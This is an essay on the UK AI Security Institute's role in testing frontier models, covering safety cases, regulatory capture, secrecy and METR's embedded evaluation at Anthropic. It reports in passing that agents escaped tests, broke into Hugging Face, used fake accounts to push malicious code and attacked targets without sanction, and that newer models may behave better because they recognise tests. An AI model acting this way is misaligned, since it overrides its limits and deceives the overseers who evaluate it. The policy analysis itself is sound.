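AISI has done more direct work on safety cases. In August 2024 it defined a safety case as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting, during training or in use. The developer starts with a claim, such as "this model cannot help an attacker break into a company's network", then divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. A reader who disagrees with the conclusion should be able to find the step that fails.

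In November 2024, AISI published a template for developers to argue that a model isn't capable of causing a particular harm. For hacking, the developer would identify the skills an attack needs and test the model on tasks that require them. The developer would then have to show that any failures came from a lack of skill, not from poor prompting or the model holding back.

Newer models have made it much harder to argue that a model is safe because it lacks dangerous capabilities. In April 2026, AISI found that Mythos Preview could take over a small, weakly defended network. A developer could not honestly claim that such a model was incapable of this, and would have to argue instead that its safeguards prevent criminals from using the ability. AISI had published an example of that kind of safety case in May 2025.

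An argument from safeguards is more complicated because safeguards are never perfect. A developer might argue that an expert needs seven hours to get past them, that its monitors usually notice within one hour, and that it can then close the account. Each of these claims needs evidence, and a government tester is well placed to provide it for the first. AISI's work on safety cases thus gives its test results a specific role in a company's decision, at least if the company writes a safety case.

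On 28 September 2026 OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* applied the idea to training. It proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documents, ideally full safety cases, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because it doubted that anyone could yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Its first guidelines cover technical safeguards, how staff run the training, and incident investigation.

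AISI had been working on safety cases for two years by then, and in February 2025 had published papers on how companies could use them to carry out their own policies. But OpenAI may not have taken the idea from AISI. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces it to older safety-critical industries, and OpenAI pointed to the same industries.

Others applied safety cases to AI at about the same time as AISI, or earlier. Researchers outside the institute published a detailed proposal in March 2024. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) followed in October and argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic had promised something similar in its policy, which *All the lab's AI safety plans* quotes. Under some conditions, the company must make an "affirmative case" that it has reduced the risks from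 models with misaligned goals to acceptable levels.

OpenAI also had a strong reason of its own. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* cites its agents' break-in at Hugging Face as a reason for stronger standards across the industry. The company had just paused its largest training run and would have wanted a better way to decide when to restart it, even without AISI.

Inspect's influence is easy to trace because METR and Apollo Research have both named it as the basis of their evaluations. Comparable evidence for safety cases would be a lab using AISI's template, citing its papers for a particular step, or asking it to review a draft. Without such evidence, the fairest conclusion is that AISI helped develop and popularise an idea that several groups were pursuing. It may have improved OpenAI's guidelines or brought them forward, but OpenAI could well have written something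 similar without it.

### The best-practice proposals of October 2026

Two weeks after OpenAI's guidelines appeared, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) set out the practices AISI considered most urgent for frontier developers. AISI argued that progress had outpaced several of the methods companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now arise earlier, during a model's development. It wants to work with the companies on better methods that could later become formal technical standards.

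AISI wrote that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements", which it has no power to do. The assurance may still help it persuade labs, because their engineers can discuss an unfinished safety practice more freely if they don't expect it to soon become a legal requirement.

The proposals are a change for AISI. In March 2025 its director said not to expect mature standards for the AI applications then in use while developers were looking ahead to far more disruptive technology (Hersey, 2025, *Don't expect mature AI standards until tech is 'more disruptive'*). By October 2026 agents had escaped from tests at several organisations, including AISI, and it had become harder to defend waiting for the technology to settle.

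It is too early to look for effects on the labs. Credit will also be hard to assign because OpenAI published its guidelines on training before AISI published its proposals. If other labs adopt similar rules, they may be following AISI or OpenAI, or reacting to the same accidents. AISI would have a stronger claim to credit if a lab adopted a specific practice that AISI had proposed first and that the lab had no commercial reason to want.

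Parliament could also give the proposals more force. In November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of safety evidence before release among the gaps in British arrangements. If ministers ever decided to require such evidence, they would need a description of good evidence, and AISI would already have drafted much of that description.

### What would the labs have found anyway?

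Even a documented fix counts as influence only if the company would otherwise have left the flaw alone or fixed it later. The most obvious alternative source of fixes is the labs' own testers, who know how the safeguards work, can see the training records, and may have a model for months. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes cases in which new models crossed thresholds for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, and the companies' own policies then triggered stronger protections. The companies also share methods through their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Its *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes emerging industry practice in testing for the same dangers that AISI tests for.

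A lab's own staff may share assumptions with the colleagues who built the safeguard, and they face pressure to finish testing before the launch. Outsiders try different attacks, but they don't have to work for a government. Private firms and non-profits such as Apollo Research and METR test unreleased models, and AISI itself used data from a public competition it ran with the security company Gray Swan AI.

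AISI probably adds least on general jailbreaks, because many other skilled people look for the same weaknesses and often find them within days of a model's launch. Its testing is probably most useful when testers need secret knowledge of weapons or real attackers. AISI has said since 2024 that state-backed testers have this advantage, but outsiders cannot check the claim.

CAISI is the closest substitute, since it also has links to security agencies and American labs have stronger reasons to give it access. OpenAI's account suggests that the two institutes divided the work. If CAISI had tested alone, OpenAI would still have learned about the flaws that exposed users' sessions, but it might have received far fewer reports about its biological safeguards. A larger CAISI could in principle do both jobs, but in 2026 it lacked both the money and a settled director.

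The labs could show how much AISI contributes by publishing how far its findings overlap with their own. For example, if a lab's staff found 20 flaws in a safeguard and AISI, working separately, found 12, of which 6 were also on the lab's list, AISI would have added 6 flaws that the lab missed.

The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many flaws exist in total. AISI found 6 of the lab's 20, or 30%. If the 12 flaws AISI found are also 30% of all flaws, the total is about 40. The two teams together found 26 different flaws, so about 14 would remain undiscovered. The estimate will be too low if both teams tend to find the same easy flaws, but it would still be far more informative than a count of "dozens".

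AISI's testing can also help by finding flaws sooner than the lab would have. If AISI reports a flaw two weeks before launch and the lab would have found it a month after launch, AISI has spared the public a month of exposure. A model with hundreds of millions of users could be misused a great deal in that time.

Comparing labs would be a less reliable way to measure AISI's effect. If the companies that admit AISI have the strongest safeguards, AISI may have improved them, but companies that care about safety are also more likely both to build good safeguards and to invite testers in.

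The White House's hold of September 2026 accidentally made a better comparison possible. If AISI attacks the three models launched during the hold and finds as many serious flaws as it usually finds before a launch, the labs and the American agencies missed flaws that AISI would have caught. If it finds very few, the labs need AISI less than British ministers suppose. AISI had not published such a comparison by late October.

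## Can testers who depend on company goodwill stay independent?

A lab that invites AISI to find flaws in its models can stop inviting it, so AISI has a reason to be careful about what it publishes. Little public evidence suggests that AISI has softened its findings to please a lab. It may have left some out, though, and outsiders can't rule that out because they don't know which models it has tested or what its contracts allow it to say. On some subjects, the British government seems to worry more about offending Washington than about offending any company.

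### What capture means for a body that regulates nothing

Regulatory capture is the tendency of a public agency to end up serving the industry it oversees. The political scientist Marver Bernstein described it in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) as a kind of ageing. A new agency has public support and sets out to be tough. Then voters and politicians lose interest, and the companies its officials meet every week become its main allies. The economist George Stigler took a more cynical view in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually want regulation because a government can keep out competitors, and that they repay politicians with votes and money.

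AISI has few favours of that kind to give, since it can't license a company or keep a rival out of the market. It produces information, so it better fits a model that the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole set out in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). In their model, a legislature can't see how a company works, but an agency sometimes finds out. The agency can hide evidence but can't fake it. The company gains if the legislature stays ignorant, so it is willing to reward the agency for reporting that it found nothing. The legislature can respond by rewarding the agency for what it reveals, or by changing the rules so that the company gains less from the legislature's ignorance.

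A lab could influence AISI without bribery by offering access to its next unreleased model as a reward. This puts AISI in much the same position as an auditor whom a company chooses and can replace. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment there in which some auditors were assigned to factories at random and paid from a central fund, and some of their measurements were re-checked. Those auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories they inspected cut their pollution.

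Regulatory capture is hard to prove. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, requires an accuser to show what the public interest was, that the agency moved away from it towards the industry's interests, and that the industry worked to cause this shift. A friendly relationship or a bad decision is not enough. The clearest proof that AISI had been captured would be evidence that it dropped or softened a finding because a lab wanted it to. Nobody has documented such a case, but outsiders would also see no evidence of one that had been successfully covered up.

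### Fear of losing access

The Ada Lovelace Institute criticised the voluntary system in 2024 because it lets companies decide what testers may see, and called for legal powers of access. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test on 1 September 2026, four weeks after AISI reported on the unsanctioned actions of Mythos 5. The White House's request is enough to explain the missing test, though a nervous official could see it as punishment for the report. Against that reading, OpenAI let AISI test GPT-6 Astra at about the same time, although one of its own models had also misbehaved in the incident.

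AISI appeared willing to criticise OpenAI, a partner, even when its access to the company's models was most uncertain. On 24 September, news broke that the White House had asked OpenAI to hold new models back from AISI. Four days later, AISI published its finding that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

This is better evidence of independence than AISI's reports on hacking ability, because no lab gains from a finding that its model attacks things it was told to leave alone. A lab may be happy for a government to announce that its model is the best hacker in the world, since that also advertises the model's capability.

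AISI also disagreed with Anthropic about the July incident. On 23 October, in a coordinated release, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) and AISI published its own investigation. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about why newer models behaved better. One explanation was improved training, which is more flattering to a developer. The other was that the newer models had realised they were being tested.

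Published criticism is only limited evidence that a tester is independent. Suppose AISI tested 30 models and published reports on five, three of them critical. A reader who sees only those five reports can't tell whether the other 25 tests found nothing interesting or AISI withheld the worst results.

### Secrecy and company review

The government's refusal in January 2026 to say which labs had given AISI early access is a reasonable cause for concern. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, cited "commercial and security sensitivities" and added that AISI aims to publish results where it can (Parallel Parliament). Yet he named three such labs in July and Gemini 4 Argon in October, and both disclosures helped the government show that the voluntary system was working. Ministers therefore seem to have some choice about when to release this information.

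A tester can keep a test secret without having been captured by the company. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. Only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they discuss it by code name. A leak could reveal a company's launch plans, and companies would soon stop giving models to a tester who leaked. But this reason for secrecy mostly disappears once the model is on sale.

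A more serious gap is that AISI's access agreements with the labs are not public, so nobody outside knows whether a lab may read a report before publication, ask for changes or block it. Some review is useful, because a lab can correct a factual mistake or point out that a paragraph would help criminals. But a lab with a veto could remove a finding just because it was embarrassing.

AISI names models when it reports how well they hack or how they misbehave, but it did not name the two models in its 2025 comparison of safeguards. Naming the weaker model would have embarrassed its developer and shown attackers which model to target. Either concern could explain the anonymity, so the omission is very weak evidence of whose interests AISI was protecting.

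### Staff who move both ways

AISI has hired several of its leaders from the labs, which can also outbid it for staff. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic in two years may not want to write the report that delays its next model. Politicians also take jobs with AI companies. Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, though the watchdog that vets former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government on their behalf.

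The prospect of a job at a lab could also make testers tougher. Labs hire people who are good at breaking safeguards, so an ambitious tester has good reason to look for flaws that others missed. The incentive is probably worse when the tester has to turn a flaw into advice, because recommending that a future employer postpone a launch may only make the tester unpopular. AISI doesn't decide on releases, which limits the damage, but outsiders can't read its private advice to labs.

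### Shared ways of thinking

James Kwak, a law professor, argued in a chapter of the same 2013 book that regulators can adopt an industry's view without any bribe or job offer, by picking up the beliefs of people they resemble, admire or know socially. He called this cultural capture. AI safety fits his description uncomfortably well because it is a small field in which testers and lab employees often went to the same universities and conferences.

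The industry has also helped define what outside testers are for. Hurel and colleagues cite the labs' Frontier Model Forum, which says outside testers can confirm that a developer's tests are sound, test its claims by independent methods, and add to its capacity. All three functions "complement rather than replace" the company's internal work. This is a sensible description of what AISI does, but anyone who accepts it as complete will probably not ask whether a tester should have a say in the release.

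However, AISI has studied persuasion and flattery, and has tested whether models admit to being AI when asked (AISI). Companies that want people to spend more time with chatbots have little to gain from most of this work. The shared culture may also bias testers towards alarm, since many people who choose to work on AI safety are more worried than the average engineer. That bias would rarely help a company that wanted to launch on time.

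### A government that wants investment

The British ministers responsible for AISI also want American labs to build data centres in the country and supply its public services, so they might discourage AISI from confronting the labs. This is probably a bigger danger for policy than for the tests. The business secretary argued that a testing law might deprive Britain of the best models, an argument that suits the labs well. By contrast, the AISI directors' public letter to the prime minister raised doubts about current safety methods that were awkward for both the labs and the government.

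Some proposals to protect AISI's access would make this conflict worse. If Britain traded electricity and building sites for guaranteed access, as Coleman and Lawrence suggest, a critical report could put both a data centre and AISI's testing at risk, so AISI would also have to worry about the Treasury's reaction.

### Is it the companies or Washington?

An institute can also keep quiet to avoid upsetting the US government, which may look just like capture by a company. The two are easiest to tell apart when the labs and the government want different things, or when only one of them has a stake in the subject.

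| What is missing | More likely cause | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of the unreleased models AISI has tested | The companies | Ministers were already refusing to name models in 2024, long before Washington objected to any test |
| The names in AISI's comparison of safeguards | The companies, or ordinary security | Naming the weaker model would embarrass its developer and help attackers |
| AISI research on bias | Washington | Ministers ruled it out three days after Vance's speech in Paris, and no lab is known to have asked for this |
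| The terms on which AISI regained access in October 2026 | Washington | The White House made the request and reportedly reversed it |
| CAISI's public reports during its 2026 pause | Washington | American officials told CAISI to stop publishing |

Commercial secrecy therefore explains more of what AISI leaves out about particular models, while deference to Washington better explains ministers' evasions about policy, such as Narayan's claim to have "retained" access that AISI had lost. Avoiding the subject may have been good diplomacy, because Britain did get the access back. But if ministers can't openly describe the dispute with Washington, they will also find it hard to tell Parliament how secure AISI's position is.

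Neither explanation accounts for every gap. The Network kept the scores in its language tests anonymous, even though it didn't need any lab's permission and the United States didn't take part.

### METR inside Anthropic

Private testers face many of the same pressures. In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a team from METR, one such tester, "employee-like access" and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it for money.

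春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic gave six METR staff company computers, desks and roughly the same access as its own risk team. They can watch how Anthropic trains its models, which AISI cannot. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the design of its models. METR keeps the six apart from its other staff because it also works with rival labs.

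Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators. At the lowest, Anthropic chooses what to show the evaluator, who needs its approval to publish anything. At the middle level, an evaluator sees more and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still demand the removal of certain kinds of information and has the final word on what qualifies, but the evaluator may say publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. METR is at the highest level, with the same publication rights and far more access.

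METR's critical review came out on 20 October, five days after the announcement, but it did not test these terms because the reviewers had agreed to the work before the announcement (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They saw only Anthropic's internal risk report, and the company could have vetoed their review or cut any part of it. Anthropic cut nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

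Anthropic had concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing goals it did not intend) was low in July 2026. By 春夏冬's account, the reviewers agreed, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. They did not credit the company's safeguards or training, and they doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples in the private report had also convinced them that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than its public documents suggested. Anthropic could have stopped the review from appearing, and it deserves some credit for allowing it.

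### What happened under the new terms

METR published two further pieces on 5 November. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk in July was low but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The finding about the threshold was very unwelcome for Anthropic, although it did not contradict the company's main conclusion.

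METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of a right to publish. METR was free to state its highest-level conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR disclosed the removal and listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

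Anthropic could have vetoed METR's first review but removed nothing from it. It had no veto over the second, yet it removed most of the key evidence, probably because METR had seen much more that time. Deeper access gives a tester better evidence, but much of that evidence is too sensitive to publish, so the public gets a more reliable conclusion that it is less able to check.

METR found that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. On 27 November the British House of Commons business committee asked for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's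 chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day that reasons for not publishing information don't justify withholding it from a committee that would receive it in confidence, and asked for a copy by 11 December (Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had made a related objection in September. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that the science of loss of control is too immature for anyone to "audit" a lab as an accountant audits a company's books. Researchers have no settled methods, so other experts need to see the evidence and argue about it. If she is right, an evaluator that keeps its evidence secret is a poor substitute for publication, even if it is trustworthy and independent.

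Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. He quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of them. He thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the standards that apply to accountants. The November findings count against the idea that METR simply tells Anthropic what it wants to hear, but they don't undermine his point about authority, which applies equally to AISI.

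### What can a state tester still offer?

| | AISI | METR at Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | British taxpayers | Donors, including AISI; nothing from AI companies except free tokens |
| What it sees | Unreleased models and some safeguards, but not how labs train their best models | Internal systems, including training |
| The lab's control over publication | Unknown, because the contracts are secret | No veto, but Anthropic can remove certain kinds of information |
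| Washington's hold on it | Foreign, so export controls can cut it off | American, so the controls on foreigners would not cover its American staff |

On this comparison, AISI has weaker access than METR, and its terms are less clear. METR also persuaded Meta to join Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies, published as the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. There is no public record of Meta giving AISI an unreleased model.

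AISI's clearest remaining advantage is its link to the security agencies, which lets it use their secret knowledge and warn a ministry or a power company without publishing anything. Private groups are catching up on some of the expertise. SecureBio, an American biosecurity organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, and 春夏冬 reports that the company gave it 110 extra pages and answered more than 70 questions. But SecureBio isn't responsible for protecting British hospitals or power stations, and it can't order anyone to prepare.

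AISI should also be more accountable, because MPs can question the minister responsible for it. That advantage is limited while ministers decline to say what AISI has tested. If AISI's contracts let it brief a committee in private, Byrne might have got from AISI some of what Anthropic refused him.

The public and private testers also depend on each other. METR lists AISI as a funder and partner, and AISI said it would ask METR to review the July incident. METR would then be judging an organisation that funds it, which is the same kind of conflict of interest that worries people about AISI and the labs. METR's policy is to disclose any conflicts it can't remove, and it would need to disclose this one prominently in the review.

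### Remedies that don't need a new law

AISI could commit to publishing a summary of every pre-release test within, say, 90 days of the model's launch. Security researchers often give a software maker about that long to fix a flaw before they reveal it, and in 2025 AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre studied how such practices might apply to AI safeguards. A fixed rule would help because AISI would no longer have to decide, test by test, whether a critical report was worth the trouble. The rule would need exceptions for unfixed weaknesses and for information that could help someone make weapons, and a lab that disliked it could stop sharing models.

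AISI could more easily copy METR's redaction statement. Each report would state whether the company had reviewed it, whether anything was removed as a result, and whether AISI's conclusions depended on the removed material. This would reveal no secrets, and a lab would find it hard to justify objecting.

The most cost-effective remedy would be a public list of tested models. After each launch, AISI could publish the model's name, the number of days it had access and whether it could switch the safeguards off. The commercial argument for secrecy is weak by then, since labs already mention AISI in some of their system cards. The list would show whether xAI and Meta take part at all, and it would show MPs how often AISI gets a model too late to be useful. It might annoy labs that share few models, but those are also the labs that public pressure might sway.

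Civil servants who leave for industry already need approval for some jobs, and their department can impose a cooling-off period. A two-year ban on joining a lab would make it harder for AISI to recruit, because its recruits take a large pay cut and may see a later lab job as making up for it. A narrower rule would do less harm. It could bar staff from testing a former employer's models for a year, and require them to stop work on a lab's models as soon as they discuss a job there. Anthropic's condition about equity also makes sense for AISI, since people who came from a lab may still own shares in it.

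Private testers need independent funding, though AISI does not. Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting firm, directly for evaluation work, but argues that in the long run the money should come from a pooled fund or from governments. The Gujarat experiment suggests Anthropic is right. However, the researchers in that experiment also assigned auditors to factories, whereas labs still choose their own evaluators.

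Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access to models. Under their November 2026 proposal, AISI would help British firms that test AI products and help set the requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. The national accreditation service would certify firms that met those requirements. AISI would also research neglected problems, such as how to trace what an AI agent has done. With more work that doesn't depend on early access, AISI could more easily risk a lab's goodwill by publishing something the lab dislikes.

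The plan has drawbacks, some of which its proponents acknowledge. AISI would need a wider mandate, and its technical staff are already its scarcest resource. It would also be promoting an industry that the government hopes will be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030, so it might go easy on British testing firms instead of American labs. Research on tracing agents carries less of that risk. It also doesn't need any lab's permission, and the US government can't stop it by asking for a model back.
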